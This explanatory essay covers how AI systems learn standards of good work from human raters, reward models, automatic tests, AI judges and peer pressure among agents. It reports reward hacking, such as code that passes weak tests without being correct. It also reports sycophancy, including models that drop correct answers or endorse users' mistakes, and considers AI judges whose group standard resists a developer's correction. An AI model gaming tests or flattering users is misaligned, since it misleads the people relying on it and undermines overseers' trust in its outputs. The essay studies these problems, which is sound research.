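# Where AI systems get their standards of evaluation: human raters, tests, other models and groups of agents

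## How an AI system comes to hold a standard of good work

AI systems that answer questions, write text or produce computer code learn what counts as good work from feedback. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts out as a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue, which is not enough to make it a useful assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at this early stage. Given a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

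Developers give a model further training in which something scores its outputs and an algorithm shifts the model towards the outputs that score well. The scores can come from paid raters, automatic tests, users, other AI models or the model itself, sometimes guided by a written list of principles. Whatever makes a source score one output above another is that source's evaluation standard, even if nobody wrote it down. Trained models now do much of the scoring, so a standard that one system learned in training can shape the next system.

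### Three standards that can come apart

Training only loosely links three separate standards: the standard of whoever gives the feedback, the standard the trained model acts on when it works, and the standard it applies when asked to judge someone else's work.

An agent can receive accurate feedback and still learn only part of what that feedback rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games using comparisons between short clips of play. In one variation, the comparisons were based on the game's true score, so they were accurate, but the agent received them only at the start of training. On Pong, although the feedback rewarded winning, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless identical volleys.

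How a model judges can also differ from how it writes. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, reports a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude-1, as judges, preferred answers of about 100 words that contained factual errors to correct answers of about 50 words. A model that judges this way may still write accurate answers itself, so an experiment on how a model grades essays is fairly weak evidence of how it writes them.

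### The training loop

The model in training, called the policy, receives a task and usually produces several different outputs. Something assigns each output a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable. The cycle repeats over many thousands of tasks.

Two features of this loop matter for everything that follows. Rewards teach only through their differences: if every attempt at a task earns the same number, the algorithm has no reason to favour any of them. For that reason, Lambert notes, many developers drop the problems that a model always or never solves and keep those it solves 20 to 80 per cent of the time. Developers also usually hold the policy close to its starting point. They do this by training on

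score − β × log(p / q)

where p is the probability the current policy gives to an output, q is the probability the starting model gave to it, and β sets how much drifting away costs. Without some such penalty, a policy can wander off towards strange outputs that happen to score well.

A rater's reasons do not pass through the loop. The policy gets a number, and any number of different habits might have earned it.

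### From comparisons to a number

Christiano and colleagues found that people can compare two outputs more easily than they can score each one consistently. People also read far too slowly to judge everything a model produces during training. Developers therefore usually train a second model, called a reward model, on a limited set of human comparisons. It predicts which output a rater would prefer, so it can score millions of outputs that nobody reads.

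The standard way to fit one uses the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives output A the score a and output B the score b, then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A 73 per cent of the time. If the rater did choose A, the penalty is −ln(0.73), about 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is about 1.31. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the total penalty over all the recorded comparisons as small as possible.

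Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73 per cent. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a high score means "better than the alternatives that raters saw", not necessarily "good". The formula also assumes that raters almost never err when the gap between scores is wide. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and built in a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random.

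*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes whose judgements OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. In a side experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy and those of other raters with 69.6 per cent, so most of what they learned was common to the group. But the contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the users wanted. OpenAI also put helpfulness to the user first during training, then told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

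### Harnesses and AI judges

Some outputs need no prediction of anyone's taste, because software can check them. An evaluation harness is the software that does this from end to end. It sets up a task, lets the system work on it, records each step, applies one or more graders and adds up the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, separates what a system writes from the outcome it leaves behind. A booking agent may announce that it has reserved a flight, and the grader looks in the database for the reservation. (An agent harness is a different piece of software, the one that gives a model its tools and lets it act.)

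The score also depends on how the harness counts successes. A system that succeeds on 75 per cent of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42 per cent of the time, so requiring consistency can turn a decent result into a poor one. A harness also applies only the checks its designers wrote. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a simulated booking task in which it found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

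Developers often use a language model to judge work that no program can check, and they write its instructions in ordinary prose. A widely copied prompt, which Lambert reprints, tells the model to judge two answers to a user's question impartially, weighing qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The model is told not to be swayed by the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants. It must explain its verdict briefly and then print a code for A, B or a tie, which ordinary software can read as a score. Other prompts ask for a mark on a single output, and their wording matters a good deal. Huyen found three common software tools that score "faithfulness" to a source text, each with different instructions. One uses a scale from 1 to 5, one uses 0 or 1, and one uses yes or no.

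AI feedback is attractive because it is cheap. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. Noise tends to average out over many comparisons, but bias accumulates because it pushes training in the same wrong direction every time.

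### One bug, four verdicts

Suppose a user asks for a function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and the model writes this:

```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function checks whether the year divides by 4. But a century year is a leap year only if it divides by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The function is wrong about 1900 and 2100 and right about every year in between.

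A paid rater might compare this function with a longer one that includes the century rule. A rater who remembers the rule and reads closely will pick the longer version, but one who doesn't will find both plausible and may well prefer the tidier one. But a rater can also notice problems that no test covers, such as a confusing explanation or an answer to the wrong question.

A leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 passes tests on 2023, 2024 and 2000, so it earns the same full marks as a correct function. Adding 1900 to the tests would expose the bug. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes solutions that pass the check without being correct as the only failure mode of this kind of reward. Lambert's textbook illustrates the method with a function for Fibonacci numbers, tested at 0, 1 and 10. A function that returns 0 for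 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for everything else would pass all three tests. A policy that learned to write such functions would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

An AI judge reads the code but does not run it unless it has tools. Its training text very probably included the century rule, so it may point out the omission. But if it favours longer answers, it will choose the correct function because it is longer, and the policy will learn to write longer code. A judge built on the same model that left out the rule may also overlook it.

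The user pastes the function into a calendar program, sees that it gives the right result for this year and clicks the thumbs-up. This is evidence from real use, which the other three lacked, but it covers only the years the user happened to try, so a mistake about 2100 could go unreported for decades.

These verdicts produce different models when used in training. The weak test suite gives both versions the same reward, so it doesn't steer the model toward either one. The suite that includes 1900 makes the bug rarer. The rater who prefers tidy code and the satisfied user both make it more common.

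### Who sets the standard, and what can overrule it

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts evaluations partly by whether they compare an output with an objective answer, a rubric (a written list of criteria), someone's subjective judgement or nothing. It classes a reward model as automated subjective judgement, which seems right because the model reproduces its raters' preferences.

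Whether AI systems could maintain a standard by themselves also depends partly on whether the feedback includes an external anchor. An external anchor is a check whose result does not depend on the models being judged, such as a known answer, a running program or a human decision.

| Source of feedback | Who sets the standard | External anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | The developer through instructions, the raters through their own judgement | Yes, a human decision |
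| Reward model fitted to raters | The same people, at the time they made the comparisons | Only in the original comparisons |
| Automatic tests | Whoever wrote the tests | Yes, a running program or known answer |
| Users | Each user, for that user's purposes | Yes, limited to what the user noticed |
| AI judge with written principles or a rubric | The author of the text, with the judge filling in its meaning | In the text, but not in the verdict |
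| AI judge without written criteria | The feedback that trained the judge | None at the time of judging |
| The model's own verdict | The feedback that trained the model | None at the time of judging |

An external anchor can still be flawed. The three-year test suite is external, but code with the bug passes it. An anchor is useful because it is independent of what the models believe. If every model involved came to believe that 1900 was a leap year, they would still fail a test for 1900.

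Over the past decade, developers have added sources to this list without dropping the older ones. The present line of work goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, in under an hour. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues developed it into a recipe that OpenAI reused, with small changes, for ChatGPT. The same year, Anthropic had a model make some of the comparisons using written principles, a method it named Constitutional AI. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced the reward model with an automatic checking function and called the result reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. OpenAI's o1, in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025, made this kind of training central to the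 industry, and developers soon used rubrics to extend a similar approach to tasks without a single right answer. Even so, Lambert reports that companies still regard human data as a major advantage over their competitors.

### Could the judging run on its own?

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for developers to want people out of the loop. Expert feedback is expensive, and it may stop being informative once models match the experts. But the paper's definition of self-improvement requires only that the loop run without continuous human supervision, and it allows outside test programs and reward models. A computer that runs the leap-year tests unattended all night meets that condition, but its standard still comes from a file that a person wrote, and deleting the file would remove the standard.

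The harder question is whether AI systems that judge one another could maintain a standard through their own reactions, without a person or outside check enforcing it. That would be an evaluation norm, a shared standard that lasts because members of a group respond to those who follow or break it. Agreement alone would not show that such a norm exists, because ten judges built on the same model will tend to agree even if none of them enforces anything.

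Theory, training experiments, simulations and deployed systems each help explain part of how an AI system comes to hold a standard of good work. Theory helps researchers decide what to look for. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes taking away agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another to see whether their shared behaviour disappears, but the proposal alone does not establish whether any existing group would pass this test. In training experiments, researchers can learn what a model picks up from a source of feedback by changing that source and holding the rest fixed. They also decide what gets scored and when training stops, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a standard would last without the researchers' control. Researchers can run the removal test on simulated groups of agents. However, Anagnou and Salge object that some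 of these studies write the stakes, the things agents act as if they care about, directly into the agents, and so cannot reveal which stakes the models bring with them. Deployed systems show what happens when no experimenter has arranged the outcome, but their owners, users or moderators might be the real reason a standard persists.

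## Theory: what would make an evaluation norm sustain itself

Suppose every AI judge in a group marks down code that has no comments. This would be an evaluation norm only if each judge keeps doing it because the others react when a judge doesn't. The judges may instead have picked up the habit separately in training, or they may all be following a developer's rubric.

Anagnou and Salge propose a definition that separates these cases. They adapt it from research on animals by Westra and colleagues, who pointed out that biologists may miss norms in other species if they look only for human abilities. Language models produce behaviour in a very different way from people, so Anagnou and Salge define a norm by what a group does and leave open how its members do it. On their definition, a group has a norm when:

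1. its members show some regular behaviour,
2. the members' reactions to one another keep that behaviour going, and
3. similar groups in similar conditions can settle on different behaviour.

Reactions can keep a behaviour going only if agents can affect one another. Each agent also needs a stake, meaning something it acts as if it cares about, and the others must be able to improve or damage it. To test whether an agent has a stake in something, researchers can threaten that thing and watch whether the agent changes its behaviour. They don't have to settle whether the agent has feelings or motives.

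A group of AI judges might meet the definition if each judge received more work when its peers rated its verdicts highly, and changed its verdicts to keep getting more work.

### Three tests

Anagnou and Salge turn each part of the definition into a test. The last test concerns equilibria, which are states in which no member can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

| Test | What researchers do | What a failure shows |
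|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Measure whether members' behaviour becomes more alike | The group has no shared behaviour to explain |
| Social maintenance | Take away members' means of affecting one another's stakes, and see whether the behaviour disappears | If the group never maintained the behaviour, its surroundings produce it (environmental scaffolding) or its members brought it with them from training |
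| Multiple equilibria | Run the group many times from similar starting conditions | If every run ends the same way, the structure of the interaction forces the outcome (social scaffolding) |

Animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the only water hole are an example of environmental scaffolding. AI judges that all run the same leap-year test are in a similar position. They all reject the faulty function, but no judge's verdict depends on the others' verdicts.

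The maintenance test needs some care because people often keep following a norm after enforcement stops. Anagnou and Salge still count such a norm if the same community enforced it earlier, so when a behaviour survives the test, researchers have to check whether the group once enforced it. They also have to measure actions, because a language model may apologise for breaking a rule, promise to change and then carry on as before. For an AI judge, that means checking whether its scores change after a sanction, whatever it writes in its explanations.

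The requirement of multiple equilibria reflects the fact that norms are partly arbitrary. Anagnou and Salge take an example from the economist H. Peyton Young, who discussed survey data on sharecropping in more than 300 Indian villages. Sharing the crop spreads the risk of a bad harvest between landowner and labourer, which helps explain why such contracts are common. But the risk does not determine how the crop is divided. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

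If every group of judges came to insist on correct code and punished members that let errors through, their standard would still not count as a norm under this requirement, because no group settled on a different one. The maintenance test matters more for whether AI judges could keep a standard going without people. The multiple-equilibria test shows whether they might have ended up with a different standard from the one people wanted.

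### A speed race and a price cartel

Anagnou and Salge use two cases from economics to show how competition differs from a norm. In the first, trading firms race to react to price changes, because the fastest firm takes the profit. A dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round-trip time between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Each firm's speed affects the others' profits, so the firms interact, have a stake and can damage one another's stakes.

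Yet every market with this design ends up in the same race to trade as fast as technology allows. If a group of firms agreed to hold back, the first to invest in speed would beat the rest, and they would have no way to punish it. Budish, Cramton and Shim, the economists whose analysis Anagnou and Salge draw on, trace the race to continuous trading. It would disappear if markets instead collected orders and matched them in frequent batches, so the race depends on social scaffolding, in this case the rules for matching orders.

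In the other case, Calvano and colleagues let learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they arrived at different prices. Many pricing patterns could last because these algorithms could retaliate against a rival that broke the pattern.

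In AI evaluation, either the scoring rule or pressure among judges could plausibly sustain a norm. If judges favour long answers, competing writers will keep lengthening theirs in every run, and a developer can stop them by changing the scoring rule. But if judges lower one another's ratings for unusual verdicts, different groups could sustain quite different standards. A developer who corrected one judge in such a group might achieve little, because its peers' ratings would push it back towards the group's standard.

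### Who punishes the judges that don't punish?

Retaliation matters because it changes which choice is best for each player. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Anagnou and Salge summarise the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri as arguing that norms can turn such a game into a coordination game, in which the best move depends on what the others do.

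Careful grading could be an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skimming the work saves a judge 2 points of effort. If nobody checks its verdicts, it will skim. If its peers check them and take away 3 points when they catch it skimming, it will grade carefully. If the peers skim too and penalise nobody, it is better off skimming. Either careful or careless grading can therefore last.

In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves, took this idea further by showing that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whether or not it benefits the group. They also showed that chance events decide which behaviour takes hold. Judges that punish one another effectively could therefore preserve a foolish standard of evaluation as well as a sensible one.

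However, according to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Boyd and Richerson's result depends on the assumption that punishers also punish members who cooperate but do not punish others. The paper calls this a questionable assumption about real people and adds that Boyd and Richerson had already found an equilibrium with substantial cooperation without it.

The assumption is meant to deal with free riders. Punishing a cheat burdens the punisher but benefits everyone. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can therefore exploit those who do it. If punishers die out for this reason, the cheats come back. One remedy is a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish.

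The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested metanorms in a computer simulation in 1986. Twenty agents had repeated chances to cheat. Cheating earned an agent 3 points and took 1 point from each of the other 19. An agent that saw the cheating could give up 2 points to take 9 from the cheater. Agents differed in boldness, the risk of being seen that they would accept, and in vengefulness, the probability that they would punish. After every four rounds the program copied the more successful agents, dropped the less successful ones and made occasional random changes.

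Axelrod concluded that punishing cheaters would not be enough to prevent cheating in the long run. He then added a metanorm, under which agents could give up 2 points to make anyone who had seen cheating and ignored it lose 9, the same penalty as for cheating. The norm against cheating took hold in all five of his runs, each of which lasted 100 generations.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the simulation with far more computing power and ran it 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm had almost always taken hold, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed later.

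Suppose an agent sees someone cheat. It loses 2 points if it punishes the cheat. If it looks away, each of the 18 other agents may notice and fine it 9 points. When all of them are fully vengeful and each has a 5 per cent chance of noticing, the expected fine is about 8 points, so the agent does better to punish. At a 1 per cent chance, the expected fine is only about 1.6 points, so it does better to look away. In the simulation, the chance of being seen cheating was also the chance of being seen ignoring it. Once a norm had succeeded, the only cheating left was very hard to see, so agents could ignore it and get away with it. Agents then became less vengeful and more willing to cheat, and the norm collapsed.

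Galan and Izquierdo also found that a stronger temptation to cheat could protect the norm. When they raised the reward for cheating from 3 points to 10, agents cheated more openly, others more often caught those who saw cheating and didn't punish it, and the norm held in almost all runs. When they cut the metanorm fines, and the points agents lost by imposing them, to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. They considered these smaller fines more realistic, since people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who fail to complain about it.

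If anything similar holds for AI judges, fewer and fewer of them might enforce a standard that nobody breaks, and a short experiment would not reveal the decline. The comparison is loose, though, because a language model with fixed parameters does not change from one generation to the next unless developers retrain or replace it. Giving a low score also takes an AI judge no more effort than giving a high one, so it has less reason to leave punishment to others. It still has some reason, because checking whether another judge deserved a low score takes work.

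### A small model of peer pressure

The following model is an illustration and does not come from the literature. A judge chooses between two standards for grading code. The right standard agrees with an external anchor, such as a complete set of tests, and the wrong standard disagrees with it. On each case where the two standards differ, the judge earns w for agreeing with a randomly chosen peer and 1 − w for agreeing with the anchor. If a share x of its peers hold the right standard, the judge can expect to earn

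right standard: w × x + (1 − w)

wrong standard: w × (1 − x)

When all its peers hold the wrong standard, x is 0. The right standard then pays 1 − w and the wrong one pays w, so the wrong standard is stable whenever w is greater than 1/2. More generally, the right standard pays better only when

x > 1 − 1/(2w)

| Weight on peers (w) | Share of peers above which the right standard pays better |
|---|---|
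| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Even when w is 0.8, judges who use the right standard score higher than those who don't if they make up 40 per cent of the group. But a single honest judge whose peers are all wrong scores 0.2, while each of the peers scores 0.8.

Suppose ten judges each pick a starting standard by tossing a coin, with w at 0.8, and then take turns switching to whichever standard gives them the higher reward. About 62 per cent of such groups start with at least five judges on the right standard, and all of these settle on the right standard. About 17 per cent start with three or fewer, and all of these settle on the wrong one. In the remaining groups, which start with exactly four, the result depends on who switches first. Identical rules therefore lead to different standards in different groups, as Anagnou and Salge's definition requires.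 Ten copies of one language model, unlike ten separate coin tosses, would probably tend to start on the same standard, and the group would stay there.

An anchor that checks only some cases gives less protection. Suppose w is 0.5, but the anchor checks one case in five and gives the judge no reward on the rest. Matching the anchor then earns an average of 0.1 per case, compared with 0.5 for agreeing with peers. A unanimous wrong standard becomes stable again, and the right one needs more than 40 per cent support to earn more reward. An anchor can also fail to distinguish the two standards, as the leap-year tests without 1900 do, and then the standard with majority support always earns more.

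In the model, the maintenance test also has a limit. If researchers stop rewarding agreement with peers, a group with the wrong standard abandons it, which shows that peer pressure was sustaining it. A group with the right standard keeps it because the anchor still rewards it, so the test can't show whether peers alone could sustain that standard. To find out, researchers would have to remove the anchor and leave the peer rewards in place.

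Even then, a developer has decided to reward these judges for agreeing. If the developer sets w at 0.8, the wrong standard lasts only as long as that reward continues, although the developer did not write the standard.

### Where an AI judge's stakes come from

An AI judge outside such a model may have no points to earn. Anagnou and Salge therefore distinguish two sources of stakes. An experimenter can introduce a stake through the prompt, for instance by telling an agent to maximise its points, but that stake lasts only while the prompt is in the model's context. An emulated stake comes from training and persists across conversations. For example, a model trained on human approval may act as though pleasing the reader matters, even when nobody is rewarding it any longer.

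Some emulated stakes may come from the human writing that models learn to predict. People often write about worrying over their standing in a group, and a model trained on this writing may act as if it had the same worry. Language models do sometimes abandon a correct answer when a simulated group gives a wrong one.

Anagnou and Salge also cite an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, who asked models to choose between items such as product descriptions and paper abstracts. The models picked versions written by language models more often than human raters did, although nothing in the prompt rewarded that choice. Anagnou and Salge think the likely reason is an emulated stake. The evidence for that seems thin, because a model that could follow such prose more easily would make the same choices. Their own behavioural criterion for a stake is that an agent changes what it does because something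 is under threat, and nothing was under threat here. Models that conform more when their vote is public than when it is secret come closer to meeting it.

Many real instructions fall between a loaded and an emulated stake. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" for its user may also be inclined to help the supplier's agent, and nobody has quantified either aim. What the purchasing agent treats as important depends partly on its training. Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing groups that work under such loose instructions with matched groups that have explicit payoffs, and comparing models before and after fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. Researchers could also replay a deployed system from a given point in its logs and cut the channels through which its agents reward or punish one another.

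The source of the stake affects whether a norm could outlast human enforcement. A norm that rests on a loaded stake needs someone to keep supplying the prompt, whereas one that rests on emulated stakes could form among deployed agents without anybody asking for it, and developers would find out only afterwards. But an emulated stake may not suit a model's situation. Human concern for reputation arguably evolved because it benefited people living in groups, and parents and peers reinforce it. A model inherits what Anagnou and Salge call a "statistical shadow" of that behaviour, and may conform where conforming gains it nothing.

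### Fine-tuning as a form of enforcement

When human raters reward a model for polite answers, they are reacting to whether it conforms, which Anagnou and Salge consider a particular kind of social maintenance. A dog trained with treats already has a stake in getting them, but in fine-tuning the developer supplies the stake as well as the reward, because the reward is the only thing the model has to gain.

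After deployment, the reward is gone but the habit remains. In Anagnou and Salge's terms, the habit is now an emulated regularity: people maintained it during training, but nobody in the model's present group ever has. They compare this with children who imitate a norm after adults have stopped enforcing it. The children still belong to the community that once enforced the norm, and that community could punish them for breaking it. But ten deployed judges that all mark down uncommented code share no such history. They would have a norm only if their reactions to one another began to affect what they did.

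This answer works best when training ends before deployment begins. Anagnou and Salge make an exception for agents that train together, because each agent's actions change the others' rewards and social maintenance can happen during training. This exception could matter for AI judges. If developers keep retraining each judge on the others' verdicts, the judges do affect one another's stakes. Developers would still decide to run each round of retraining, but they might no longer choose the standard the judges apply.

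### Whether stable norms need institutions

Axelrod's agents could all recognise cheating, and Calvano's algorithms could read a rival's price. Bad grading of written work is harder to recognise, since even the judges' instructions can differ, as Huyen found with "faithfulness". Judges who are all willing to punish bad grading could still end up punishing one another for following different standards.

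Hadfield argued in *Alignment is social* (2025), a talk on what human societies can teach AI developers, that human groups get around this problem through institutions. Hadfield uses the word broadly. Courts and legislatures are institutions, but so is a conversation among colleagues about whether it was acceptable to leave the milk out, because such conversations have their own rules. All of these sort behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable. Early human groups could do this by talking around the fire, but as groups grew and their members became more varied, they began to need elders, chiefs and eventually courts to decide what was acceptable.

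In simulations, Hadfield calls such an authoritative source an altar. It has authority only because every agent knows that the others will consult it when they decide whom to punish. For similar reasons, Hadfield doubts that developers can align a model by training it on a written constitution alone. A phrase such as "due process" has to be vague to survive decades of change, so societies need courts, with rules about evidence and argument, to work out what it means in a particular case. Rubrics for AI judges also need interpreting, and each judge currently does this on its own.

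The rival, bottom-up view is that members' reactions to one another are enough to sustain a norm. Calvano's pricing algorithms support this view, since they punished price cuts without any institution. But a price is a single number, and Hadfield's argument seems much stronger for essays, research papers and other work that leaves room for interpretation. Her claim is also hard to test because she uses "institution" so broadly. If any settled way of discussing behaviour counts as one, almost every group with a norm will have an institution.

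Evidence about people gives the bottom-up view only limited support. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in laboratory games. But he finds that ethnographic evidence on decentralised punishment, and historical evidence on how communities managed shared resources, do not support the claim that it sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* describes complex societies as keeping enforcement by ordinary members and adding central enforcement, written or unwritten rules, and groups nested inside larger groups.

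Institutions also don't solve the free-rider problem. Every judge can learn from an altar what to punish and still have no reason to take on the burden of punishing. Hadfield answers that members punish partly because they expect others to punish them if they don't. This is a metanorm, and metanorms usually failed in the end in Galan and Izquierdo's simulations. People may have an additional motive. *Punishment*, a paper on how punishing could have evolved, notes that people in laboratory games pay to punish even when nobody is watching and others share the benefit. It is an open question whether language models have inherited anything like this from human writing.

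What Hadfield calls silly rules may be another way to sustain enforcement. A silly rule has arbitrary content and no direct effect on anyone's welfare, yet in her earlier models such rules did a lot to maintain a group's normative structure. This fits Galan and Izquierdo's finding that a norm lasted longer when agents broke it more openly. Minor rules about formatting, for example, could give AI judges frequent, low-stakes occasions to see whether their peers still enforce anything.

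If a person writes the rubric and settles disputes about it, AI judges have an institution, but their standard still depends on people. They would have their own institution if they all deferred to one judge on hard cases and marked down any judge that did not. In August 2025, Hadfield's laboratory was testing whether altars help artificial agents fit into a group, and whether newcomers do better when their instructions direct their attention to what the group punishes. Hadfield suspected that fitting in would be too hard for the agents without a source like an altar, especially in a group with many silly rules.

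## Training experiments with human raters, automatic tests and written principles

When people set the standard through ratings, tests or written principles, a model quite often learns something slightly different from what they intended. This difference may then affect how the model judges other systems.

### Strict raters, lenient raters and halo effects

Two people can agree about the merits of a text and still give it different marks. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies methods from educational testing to this problem. Raters can be severe, marking everything low, or lenient, marking everything high. Others show centrality, keeping to the middle of the scale, which hides differences between good and bad work. In a halo effect, a rater's impression of one quality affects the marks for another. For example, a rater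 may give a smoothly written summary full marks for accuracy without checking the facts.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used data from an OpenAI project on summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters marked summaries from 1 to 7 for factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including various models, human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. At least two raters marked each of 371 summaries. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement was 0.50 for factual accuracy and 0.31 for coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low figures to the fact that most raters rarely gave low marks.

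To separate a rater's habits from the quality of the work, they use a formula called the many-facet Rasch model:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

Here P(k) is the probability that a rater gives the mark k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next mark down. Difficulty is a property of the criterion, while severity is a property of the rater. The threshold reflects how readily that rater moves up to mark k. If a rater of average severity is equally likely to give a summary 5 or 6, a rater who is half a unit more lenient will choose 6 over 5 about 62 per cent of the time, and a rater who is half a unit more severe will do so about 38 per cent of the time.

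One of the 15 raters was severe and used the middle of the scale unusually often, and three others were consistently lenient. The choice of statistical model also changed the ranking of the summarisers. On raw averages, a summariser trained on the news sites' own summaries came just ahead of one trained on human feedback. A simpler statistical model that left out rater severity reversed their order, and the full model changed the ranking more drastically.

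Severity should distort the results less when raters compare outputs, as they did for InstructGPT, because a severe rater judges both harshly. But a halo effect still favors the smoother answer. The Rasch adjustment measures each rater against the others, so if all 15 gave extra credit for fluent prose, the formula would count fluency as quality, and so would a reward model trained on their marks.

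### What people's preferences reward

Researchers have to look at what the winning answers have in common to find preferences that raters share. In the Cambridge thesis *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, Findeis (2026) calls this the Inverse Constitutional AI problem. Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce judgements, and the inverse problem is to find a short list of principles, such as "choose the answer with more formatting", that would reproduce existing judgements.

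Findeis built a toolkit called Feedback Forensics on this method to detect which personality traits (the style, tone and character of an answer) human feedback encourages. These traits differ between uses and between expert raters, non-expert raters and language models acting as raters. A developer who replaces experts with cheaper raters may therefore change a model's personality without meaning to. However, a principle that predicts people's choices is not necessarily the reason for them. For example, raters might seem to like long answers when they actually like the extra information.

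The best-studied of these traits is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and often gave up a correct answer when the user merely asked if they were sure. The researchers also had a language model label the qualities of answers in about 15,000 human comparisons, and measured which qualities predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors.

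They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. In 95 per cent of cases, it preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the user's mistake to a brief correction. Fuller, more tactful corrections did better, so the reward model was partly responding to how well the answers were written. The assistant was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the ratings cannot be the only cause.

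In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how AI systems respond to users' conduct rather than their opinions. Across 11 models, AI systems endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with some 1,600 participants, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the flattering answers as better. Training on ratings like these will produce more flattery, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

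Better-trained raters would help with severity, but probably less with this problem, because the participants accurately reported what they liked, which differed from what was good for them.

### Rewards from tests

Developers turned to automatic checks partly because flattery can't influence the result. Before R1, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output had the required format. During training, the model's success rate on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

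DeepSeek's algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards it or away from it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With eight attempts, and a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the formula gives these values:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
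|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none failed |

The algorithm reinforces a rare success most strongly. This is useful when the model has found a real solution to a hard problem. But if the only attempt that passed exploited a gap in the test, the algorithm gives the exploit the same +2.65.

Tests also give no feedback on anything they don't check. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, because nothing in its reward discouraged that. DeepSeek used R1-Zero as a source of reasoning behaviour for the full R1 model. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) lists the stages of R1's training: worked examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, further training on selected outputs and a final round of reinforcement learning. People at DeepSeek also had to notice the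 language switching and add a reward for keeping to one language.

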